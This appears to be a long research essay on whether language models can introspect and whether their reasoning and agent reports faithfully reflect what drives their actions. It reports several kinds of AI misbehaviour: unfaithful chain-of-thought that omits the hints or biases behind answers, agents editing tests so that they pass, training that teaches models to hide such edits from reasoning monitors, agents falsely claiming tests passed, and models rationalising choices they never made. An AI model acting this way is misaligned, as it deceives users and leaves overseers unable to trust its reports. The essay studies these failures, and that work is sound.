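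For an answer to count, the model had to report noticing something before it mentioned the word. Otherwise it might have started talking about bread because the injection made "bread" more likely, and then inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, did best, succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective layer and strength. The publicly released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

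With a weak injection the models usually reported nothing unusual, and with a very strong one they fixated on the concept or wrote nonsense. In one answer, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept, so a user who didn't already suspect something would have learned very little by asking.

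Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected an injection and named the right word. When the model succeeded, it often added that the thought felt intense or out of place, but the experiment could not check those descriptions.

### Something, but what?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on the open models Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 14 per cent at any layer. Llama's best figures were 32 and 13 per cent. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" three-quarters of the time. If it had roughly detected the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept.

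When the injection stopped before the answer began, Qwen still detected it about as often, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less. This suggests that the injection often pushes the correct word into the answer, which can happen without the model recognising the concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something has happened without knowing what. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people come up with the explanation afterwards. The parallel is loose, because the shoppers who chose stockings didn't notice that anything had influenced them.

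An injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer in wording to the original. At one layer and strength where detection seemed to work, Qwen agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought of its own more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so a bias towards yes does not explain the whole effect. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that researchers had injected a thought into another model.

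*Introspection or entropy?*, an online essay that reports tests on 14 open models, offers the simpler explanation that an injection makes a model less sure of whatever it would otherwise have answered. Models normally start fairly confident that they detect nothing, so losing confidence looks like detecting something.

Counting yes answers can miss the same loss of confidence on other questions. A model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. If the score for yes minus the score for no is *x*, and these are the only two answers, the probability of yes is

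1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose *x* is −4 for "Did you detect an injected thought?" and −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", and an injection raises both by 3. The probability of yes rises from 2 to 27 per cent on the first question, but only from 0.005 to 0.09 per cent on the second. To someone counting answers, the model would appear to detect injections while still answering the factual question correctly.

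In the essay's results, injections generally made models less certain of their firm answers, whether those answers were yes or no. Models became less sure that the Earth isn't flat, and several also became less sure that it is round. They were no better at confirming an injected thought about oceans when the injected concept was oceans than when it was masquerades. But models varied a lot. In some, the injection changed answers to the detection question much more than answers to the factual questions, and in others much less.

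The models could have noticed a disturbance without knowing its content, so their failure to tell oceans from masquerades doesn't show that they detected nothing. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used tests whose results a general shift towards yes can't explain. In Llama 3.1 8B, injections moved answers to the detection question and to factual questions towards yes by almost exactly the same amount, so its yes answers were no evidence of detection. But the same model could pick out which of ten sentences contained the injection up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. It could also tell which of two injections was stronger up to 83 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Even this may not require the model to represent its own state. A disturbed sentence might attract more of the model's processing and so make its number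 a more likely answer.

There is also some evidence that models have dedicated machinery for detecting injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined another open model, Gemma3-27B, and found components that respond to many different injections and suppress later components that would otherwise produce "No". An earlier version of the model, trained only to continue text, reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. In a different model, with several published stages of training, the ability to tell the difference appeared after training that compared preferred answers with rejected ones.

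Low detection rates may partly reflect what models have learned to say about themselves. When Macar and colleagues removed a pattern of activations associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 11 to 64 per cent and its false alarm rate from 0 to 7 per cent. They suspect that training a model to deny having thoughts also suppresses some true reports.

### Did you mean to say that?

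Noticing that something is odd is very different from knowing one's aim. In another experiment, Lindsey comes closer to testing the latter by asking a model whether it meant to do something.

Lindsey asked models to read a sentence and answer with the word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer, inserting a random word such as "bread" as if the model had written it. The next message asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

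Lindsey then repeated the test but injected the activations for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the inserted answer. Opus 4.1 became less likely to disown the word, and sometimes claimed it had meant to say "bread" and made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. Injecting the matching concept had more effect than injecting an unrelated one. Injecting the concept after the inserted word, while the model read the follow-up question, didn't have a similar effect.

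The model therefore used activations from before the answer, which carry information about what it was inclined to say, and didn't just judge from the text whether "bread" was a sensible answer. When a model reads an edited transcript, it recreates that inclination, and Lindsey's result suggests that some models can compare it with the recorded word. General uncertainty doesn't explain this well, because an unrelated concept should make the model uncertain too.

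The model was wrong to claim "bread" as its own, because it hadn't produced the word. But the injection may well have made "bread" the word it was about to say, in which case it was partly right about its inclination. Its explanation was wrong either way, because the word had come to mind only through the injection.

An inclination to say a particular word next is at most a very small intention. It need not guide anything the model does afterwards, and a model that can detect it may still be unable to say whether it is trying to repair a parser or get the tests to pass. In the number game, the model could learn from the same check only that 7 was one of the numbers it might have said.

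Wang, Mahajan and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied inserted answers without altering any activations (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*). They chose questions on which a model had a consistent preference and inserted answers that went against it. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 per cent of these answers as not its own, with no false alarms.

Models also often went back to their usual preference without mentioning that the inserted answer wasn't theirs, which left an unexplained change of course in the transcript. They could instead flag the answer but keep it, because different cues drove the two responses. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether models flagged the answer, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they abandoned it. A careful reader can notice a change of style from the text alone, so a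 model that flags an inserted answer hasn't necessarily drawn on its earlier inclination.

Wang and colleagues also inserted turns into records of longer software tasks. Models sometimes disowned the inserted turns, but whether they did so depended heavily on the set of tasks, whether the task had succeeded, and hidden formatting quirks.

### Preferences set by training

A preference learned in training is in the model's parameters before anyone writes a prompt. *Self-Interpretability* trained models to make choices for invented characters, then tested whether the models could report the learned preferences when nothing in the context revealed them.

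GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, learned from 5,000 example choices, 50 for each of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Hidden weights from −100 to 100 set how much each attribute counted for or against a flat, so Macbeth could prefer low ceilings. The researchers then fitted weights to new choices the models made. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

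Next, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, in a fresh context with none of their choices. They then trained each model further on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on characters whose preferences they had never trained, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and those fitted to their choices. For the original models, it compares their guesses with the trained models' choices.

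| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, original model's guesses | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Unlike in the number game, the reports here could be right or wrong, because the models weighted ceiling height in a certain way whether or not anyone asked about it. They described that weighting far better than the original models could guess it. The reports were still rough, since a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in the weights unexplained, and one of 0.75 leaves about 44 per cent. Each report was also an average of up to ten answers, so the single answer a user would normally get is probably less accurate.

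The people who chose between homes did about as well without any training in reporting their weights, though they could remember the hundred choices they had just made.

The improvement on untrained preferences shows that practice did more than teach the models about particular characters. It is less clear whether practice made them better at examining how they choose. The models could use common sense about what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal both to make choices and to report on them, and practice may have helped them apply it more consistently. Comparing their reports with another model's guesses about the same characters would help settle this.

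The researchers say they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes without drawing on whatever drives their choices. The descriptions would then be accurate only because they came from the same examples as the choices. If later training or a different prompt changed only the choices, the model might keep reporting its old weights. Researchers could test this by altering a weight directly in the activations, as Lindsey did with single words, and checking whether the report changes too.

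## Does the reasoning a model writes before acting show what drives the action?

Many agents now write their reasoning before each step, so a user can read it without asking for a separate report. Suppose the agent with the failing test writes that the test expects the wrong date format, and then edits the test file. That reasoning may have led to the edit, or it may only make the edit look sensible.

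### Working or argument

A model may be unable to multiply two long numbers in one pass, so it writes down partial results and builds on them. It needs this reasoning to reach the answer, and if someone changes one of the partial results, the answer will probably change too. But a model can say whether Lionel Messi plays football without writing any reasoning first. If the prompt asks for reasoning anyway, the model will write an argument for an answer it would have given regardless.

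*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls reasoning post-hoc if the model generates it after the conclusion is established. It tests for this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking the model to answer immediately. If the answer stops changing after a certain sentence, the later sentences probably did not help produce it, even though the model wrote them before answering.

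Post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate. If Anna decides to open the window because it is stuffy, and only then thinks "it's stuffy", the thought didn't affect her decision, but it gives her reason correctly. Reasoning that a model needed to reach its answer can also mislead, by leaving out something else that influenced the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore separate causal faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. Reasoning is causally faithful if the answer depended on it, and explanatorily faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached the answer. A user who wants to know an agent's goal mainly needs explanatory faithfulness.

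### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and others introduced the best-known test of explanatory faithfulness in 2023, with a design that resembles the stocking study. Suppose a model usually answers C to a multiple-choice question, and a researcher adds a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A and argues for it on the merits, without mentioning the professor, its reasoning has left out what caused the switch. The models tested in 2023 did this, and their arguments were plausible.

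In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic ran the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 39 per cent of the cases where it had used one. *Lie to Me* (2026) put the figure for the same model at 74.8 per cent. The studies used different questions, hints and judges, and the choice of judge can change the result substantially. Within *Lie to Me*, one language model acting as judge classified 69.7 per cent of all the reasoning it read as faithful, while a pipeline combining text patterns with another model classified 82.6 per cent as faithful. Some cases are hard to classify. If a model writes "the professor says A, but let me check" and then argues for A, it has mentioned the hint without admitting that the hint decided its answer.

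Which text the user sees also matters. Reasoning models produce thinking text and then an answer, and many commercial products show only the answer, sometimes with a summary of the thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 55.4 per cent of cases, only the thinking text contained an acknowledgement of the hint, and in 11.8 per cent neither the thinking text nor the answer did. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time.

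### One answer to opposite questions

Misleading reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted anything. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models yes-or-no questions such as whether one film came out later than another, and separately asked the same question with the films swapped. The two answers should be opposite, but models sometimes said yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time.

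For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered no. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river. But when asked whether it is, the model wrote that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense, and again answered no. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the reversed one in 126 of 200.

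Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no on that type of question overall, and the question it did worse on had to be the one whose correct answer went against that lean. The table gives the rates for some of the models, all of which have newer successors.

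| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

More thinking did not always help. When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking allowance from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate went up slightly. With the larger allowance, it invented reasons for answers to some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

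Some of these arguments may reflect the model's actual reasoning from incorrect facts. If swapping two films makes a model recall 1994 as a release date instead of 1997, the wrong date could lead it to the wrong answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the errors consistently favoured the answer the model leaned towards and they could partly detect this leaning in the model's activations before any reasoning began. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

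The low rates at the bottom of the table are only mildly reassuring. A model may answer both versions correctly and still leave out of its reasoning what determined its answers, which this test would not detect.

### When models stop taking the hint

Both tests depend on models making mistakes, and better models make fewer. If a hint changes the answer to only five questions in a thousand, researchers have only five cases in which to check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. Claude Opus 4 largely ignored the hints, and when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it dropped the measure and wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness. Ignoring a professor's hint shows good judgement about that hint, but it doesn't show that the model's reasoning is candid about other influences.

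The signal is weaker than it was, but the 10,506 cases from open-weight models show that hints still work on many systems. Hints also still change some answers from newer Claude models, especially when the hint is correct. However, the test works only when a hint changes the model's answer, so it is a poor way to compare models that differ in how easily hints sway them.

### Predicting the next answer

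Mayne and colleagues propose a measure of faithfulness that works even when the model makes no mistake. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. Suppose a model decides that a patient does not have heart disease and cites his age. An observer would expect a different answer for an otherwise identical patient of another age, and can check whether the model gives one.

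They took 7,000 pairs of cases from data on health, business and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two details. Five other models tried to predict the answer to the second case, first from the answer to the first case alone and then with the explanation as well. The measure, called normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

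(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent.

The gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent across the 18 models tested. In absolute terms, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Most explanations were written for a user, but the conclusion was the same when the predictors read the chain of thought.

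Any sensible explanation might help, though, regardless of which model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
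| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The models meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard, which requires a report to be more accurate than an observer's. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But an outsider's explanation produced between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain, so most of what the models' own explanations convey is what any capable model would have guessed. The remaining advantage could come from access to the thinking text, although the Gemma models, which don't produce any, had a small advantage too. Models may also have learned facts about their own habits in training, without examining anything as they answer.

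The averages don't show some bad failures. For 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. The conference abstract of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls these explanations "egregiously misleading". The rate was 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car drive on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that driving on would kill four women, it swerved. The explanation never mentioned sex. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

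Such cases don't seem to be mainly attempts to hide prejudice. In predictions of people's income, the explanations misled most often when a person's education or occupation changed, while changes in race and sex made little difference. Randomness isn't the main cause of the shortfall either. A model that gives different answers on different runs can't be predicted perfectly, but for Qwen3-32B the best possible predictor could still have reached a gain of 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent using the model's explanations.

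### Does the explanation contain enough?

An explanation can improve a prediction and still leave out much of what determined the answer. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, test whether an explanation contains enough to determine the answer. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant's income is too low. The researchers give the model that explanation, have it write other applications that fit the explanation, and ask it to decide on those. If it approves some of them, low income wasn't enough to determine the original decision.

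Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on the range of cases considered. Low income may be enough to explain every decision among applicants with no savings, but not in a group where some have a million in the bank. Letting the model write the alternative cases makes the test easier to pass, because those cases can share the model's usual assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were still generally insufficient, and that those from larger or more accurate models were hardly any better.

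This fits the gains in prediction quite well. The explanation "income too low" helps an observer predict the model's decision on the next applicant, even if the model also looked at savings and didn't say so.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to choose a financial adviser for a client described by 18 facts, and to name the three facts that had most influenced the choice. They then changed one fact at a time and recorded how often the choice changed. In 57.6 per cent of responses, at least one unnamed fact affected the choice more than the least influential of the three named facts.

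That figure probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. It compares the most influential of 15 unnamed facts with the least influential of three named ones, and each change was tried only three times, so chance will produce some of the omissions. In a second task, where models rated the risk of a prompt, the rate was only 25.8 per cent, but each prompt contained just three or four risky elements, so there was little to omit.

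Thinking longer did help the models choose which facts to name. Pawar and colleagues also masked all the facts but one, to see which facts were enough on their own to preserve the choice. By this measure, GPT-5.4 left out a more influential fact in 76 per cent of its adviser recommendations with reasoning switched off, and in 40 per cent at the highest reasoning setting.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

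None of these tests shows when the model settled on its answer, but researchers can investigate this by looking for the answer in the model's activations before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this with five small 2024 models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer yes and no, and subtracted the no average from the yes average. The closer a new question's activations pointed in the resulting direction, the more likely the model was to answer yes.

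They scored this method by the probability that it ranks a random yes case above a random no case, which would be 0.5 for guessing. For every model, it scored at least 0.993 on judging whether a social action is acceptable and at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also improved the models' accuracy most on logical deduction, so they apparently worked out more of the answer as they wrote on that task.

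As with the brain scans in the two-button experiment, an answer that researchers can read in advance may still change. Cox and colleagues could read the models' original answers about anachronisms almost perfectly in advance, but when they replaced the reasoning with reasoning that led to the wrong conclusion, every model changed more than half of its answers. The advance readings therefore seem to reflect a strong inclination more than a commitment.

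A model's inclination towards an answer can shape its reasoning. When Cox and colleagues added the "yes" direction to the activations while a model wrote its reasoning, it often switched to yes, more often than when they added a random direction of the same size. Sometimes it invented a premise to fit the new answer, as when one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Because the researchers created the conflict themselves, the experiment shows that models can rationalise an imposed answer but doesn't measure how often they rationalise without intervention.

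Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger reasoning models as they wrote out their thinking. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its activations so far, and compared it with another language model that could only read the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probe was accurate almost from the beginning, long before the other model could tell the answer from the text. On graduate-level science questions, both started near chance. Their accuracy then improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, while some gap remained for GPT-OSS 120B.

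A model can go on writing as if it were undecided when its answer is already easy to read from the activations. But its expressions of doubt may still reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's confidence also shifted a lot.

A probe can also detect something other than a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested activations from just before a model named a wrong candidate answer in its reasoning. From these they could predict the candidate 96.6 per cent of the time, but the final answer only 22.1 per cent of the time, close to the 18.6 per cent expected from guessing. Some probes that seem to detect a decision may therefore detect only the next word. With another model, task and probe, however, Han and colleagues found the final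 answer much easier to predict than the next candidate. The objection is also weaker against Cox and colleagues, because the next word in their experiment was the first word of the reasoning, not the answer.

*Why2Speak* (2026) warns that activations recorded after the reasoning may contain information copied from it, so finding the stated reason in them doesn't show that it existed before the reasoning was written. In the model it examined, the decision formed late in the reasoning.

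Even a probe that perfectly predicted an agent's action would not reveal its goal. If researchers could read the decision to edit the test from the agent's activations before it began to reason, they would know that its later argument about date formats hadn't produced the edit. They still wouldn't know whether the agent's goal was to correct a faulty test or only to make the test pass.

### When the model has to write

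If a problem is hard enough, a model can't solve it without writing out its reasoning. The research organisation METR relied on this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B maths questions that the models had always got wrong, along with a clue to each answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others required working it out, such as by counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002.

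When the clue was too complex for a model to use without written reasoning, the model almost always wrote out the steps it took to use it. METR found only three possible exceptions in 21,272 runs, and those may have been labelling errors. Another model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, recognised 99.3 per cent of the runs in which a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the others.

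The result depends on a relaxed standard. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it showed the main steps or admitted using a clue. In one of its illustrations, the model does the sum from the clue but falsely claims to have seen it in a dream, and this passes because all the working is shown. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and this prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

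This evidence is encouraging for detecting long plans, but much less so for identifying motives. METR argues that covert sabotage and other dangerous plans are probably complex enough that a model would benefit from writing them out. That seems plausible for plans with many steps. But an agent can act on a simple goal, such as getting the tests to pass, by changing one line of a test without writing the goal down.

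### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

Fewer tasks will likely require models to write out their reasoning. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do more in a single pass as they improve, so their explanations will less often be part of how they reach an answer. In 2026, some developers also said, in general terms, that their models' written reasoning was becoming less informative.

Training can make this worse. Suppose developers give an agent 6 points for repairing the parser and 9 for editing the test, because they haven't noticed that the edit is cheating. A monitor then reads the reasoning and deducts 5 points whenever the agent writes that it will edit the test to make it pass. Announcing the edit and making it now scores 4, which is less than the 6 for an honest repair, but making the edit without announcing it still scores 9. If the agent happens to do this, training will reinforce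 it, and the developers will see the announcements disappear from the reasoning while the edits continue.

This can happen without the agent intending to hide anything, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward. Bowen Baker and others warned of this risk in 2025 and called the result obfuscation. The risk applies to pleasant reasoning as much as to alarming reasoning. If people reward explanations for sounding careful, a model will learn to sound careful whether or not it was careful.

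Mayne and colleagues suggest rewarding a model's explanations for how well they help an observer predict its other answers. GPT-5.2 would then get a lower reward for citing a principle of inaction that it abandons when the victims change. It could get a higher one by admitting that sex affected its choice or by sticking to the principle, either of which would make the explanation more accurate. Making the argument sound better would not increase the reward.

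## Do AI agents describe accurately what they have done and why?

An agent that works on a program for an hour produces more reasoning than most people will read, so its user tends to rely on the final summary. Suppose the agent with the failing test finishes with "I fixed the date fault and all tests pass." The user can check the action log to see whether the agent ran the tests after its last change, but checking the reasons it gives takes experiments.

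### Plan, log and report

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared what coding agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 sessions with real developers. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, and about 83 per cent of the sessions used the Claude Code scaffold. To compare written plans and reports with tool calls, the researchers sorted every planned step, logged action and reported claim into six types of action, such as reading a file, writing to one or running a command.

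Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, change the program and run the tests. It reads two files, changes the program, reads another file, changes the program again and stops without running the tests. Then it reports that it changed the program and that all tests pass.

| Record | Sequence of types |
|---|---|
| Plan (P) | read, write, run |
| Log (L) | read, read, write, read, write |
| Report (R) | write, run |

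Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. Here the claim about changing the program matches one of the five actions and the claim about the tests matches none, so omission is 0.8.

The other two measures use the longest common subsequence, LCS, which is the length of the longest series of steps that two records share in the same order, with gaps allowed:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

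repair = (LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)) / |R|

Divergence is the share of the plan's steps that are missing from the log. The log contains two of the three steps, "read" and "write" but not "run", so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log. Both steps in this report appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5.

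On average, agents mentioned 9.4 per cent of their actions in their reports. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, they abandoned 27.7 per cent of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change or remove an agent's code later when the agent had departed further from its plan. An agent may abandon a step because it has found that the fault is somewhere else.

Reports weren't generally closer to the plan, since the median repair score was zero. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

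### Does the report drift back to the plan?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this result to the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. By their summary, she argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that people use plans as resources while acting, but that plans don't control what they do. When people seem to have followed a plan, much of that impression comes from how they describe their actions afterwards. A man who runs out of cream and improvises half a recipe may still tell his guests that he made the recipe. Her opponents replied that plans do control action and that departures from them are exceptions. Earlier planning software didn't describe what it had done, so researchers couldn't use it to test her claim.

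The correlation is weaker support for Suchman than it looks, because part of it follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan. Anything the report shares with the plan, it then also shares with the log, so repair can't be above zero whatever the agent writes. As the agent drops steps, higher scores become possible. It follows from the formulas that repair can be at most

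divergence × |P| / |R|.

The median plan had six steps and the median report four claims. With those lengths, the highest possible score rises from 0 at zero divergence to 0.5 at one-third and 1 at two-thirds. Scores would therefore probably rise somewhat with divergence even if the reports were written at random.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the relationship barely weakened when they controlled for the lengths of the three records. Controlling for length doesn't remove the problem, because the limit on repair also depends on which steps the plan and log share. A better check would pair each plan and log with a report from another session and measure how much of the correlation remains. They don't report this baseline, though the real correlation may well be higher.

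The way the researchers sorted tool calls and prose into six types could also create a link between divergence and repair. They classified tool calls by the tool and command, but prose by the words in it. If a phrase such as "tidy up the handler" matched none of the listed words, it would fall under the type "other" in both the plan and the report, while the edit itself would count as writing. The session would then score high on both divergence and repair, even though the agent had done what it planned and reported it correctly.

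These types are also too broad to detect the departures from a plan that a user might care about most. If an agent plans to repair the parser but edits the test instead, its divergence is zero, because both the plan and the action count as writing.

What counts as the plan is also debatable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled agents' task lists with plans stated in prose, and the two agreed poorly in sessions that had both. Agents often wrote the prose plans later, after reading some code, so some of the planned steps were stated when the agent was already well into the task. Those steps are closer to concurrent reports than advance ones.

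### Short reports and doubtful claims

The figure of 9.4 per cent is low largely because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and each claim could match at most one action. Four claims could therefore cover no more than 7 per cent of 59 actions, even if all four were true and one of them, such as "I updated the date format in all twelve files", described several actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report covering every action would be as long as the log.

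They also had a language model read each report and list the types of action it implied. They scored each list against the log with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of real actions that were listed. The average was 0.20 and the median 0.14, where 1 is perfect. But a list that named four of 59 real actions, with no errors, would score only 0.13, so this result too mostly reflects length.

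According to the abstract, neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction. But the body of the article gives an omission rate 1.6 percentage points higher when developers later changed or removed the agent's code. The difference is statistically reliable but too small to help anyone spot a bad session.

Users probably care more about whether a report's claims are true than about how many actions it covers. The study checked claims against the log automatically, using simple rules for some and a language model for the rest, and found no support for 35.3 per cent of them. The researchers then hand-coded 99 of the claims the model had judged. They found support for 36, whereas the model had found support for 66. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sensibly draw no conclusions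 from the 35.3 per cent. The hand-coded figure isn't an estimate for reports in general either, because they chose the 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts.

One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no push. A missing log entry doesn't prove that a claim is false, since the developer might have run the tests in another window, but the agent would still have had no basis in its own work for the claim.

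### Explaining a choice someone else swapped

Comparing agents' reports with logs doesn't test the reasons agents give. Researchers can test those by swapping the chosen option for another and asking for an explanation of the choice, as they have done with people choosing faces and jam. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) did this with both people and language models.

Fifty online annotators each read 20 pairs of answers from an AI system and picked the better answer in each pair. Developers often pay for this work and use the choices to train models. For four of the pairs, the next page showed only the rejected answer, under a heading that presented it as the annotator's choice, with a request for a justification. The annotators noticed 9 per cent of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

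Annotators who missed the swap didn't always invent a reason. Only 21 per cent of the justifications clearly drew on the swapped text. For example, one annotator, who had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the swapped answer for a detail that only it contained. Another 34.5 per cent fitted the answer the annotator had really chosen, and these annotators may have remembered their reasons correctly and hardly looked at the page. A further 35.5 per cent were too vague to tell. Language models first sorted the justifications, and Wu's team then checked the sorting by hand.

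Wu also asked fifteen language models to choose the better answer in each of 200 pairs and explain each choice. The next message falsely stated, in a calm tone, that the model had preferred the other answer, and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 per cent of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 per cent of the time. In one early trial, DeepSeek-V3 called an answer unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same answer as focused and clear after the user said the model had chosen it.

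A model's earlier answer is still in its context, so it can reject a false statement by rereading that answer. Wu therefore repeated the test with only a letter as the first answer and no written reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7 per cent of the false statements, up from 1.5 per cent. Three other models also became significantly worse, one improved, and six still rejected almost every false statement.

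Wu concludes that some models detect a swap by shallow text matching. However, the letter was still in the context, so DeepSeek-R1 could have rejected the statement by reading one character, and it may have been deferring to the user. In a separate test, the user named the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better, and the models switched in a median of 91.4 per cent of cases. The swap experiment doesn't distinguish between a model that knows what it chose but rationalises the other choice to go along with the user, and one that has lost track of its choice and gives an explanation closer to confabulation.

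### Sticking with an answer that looks like its own

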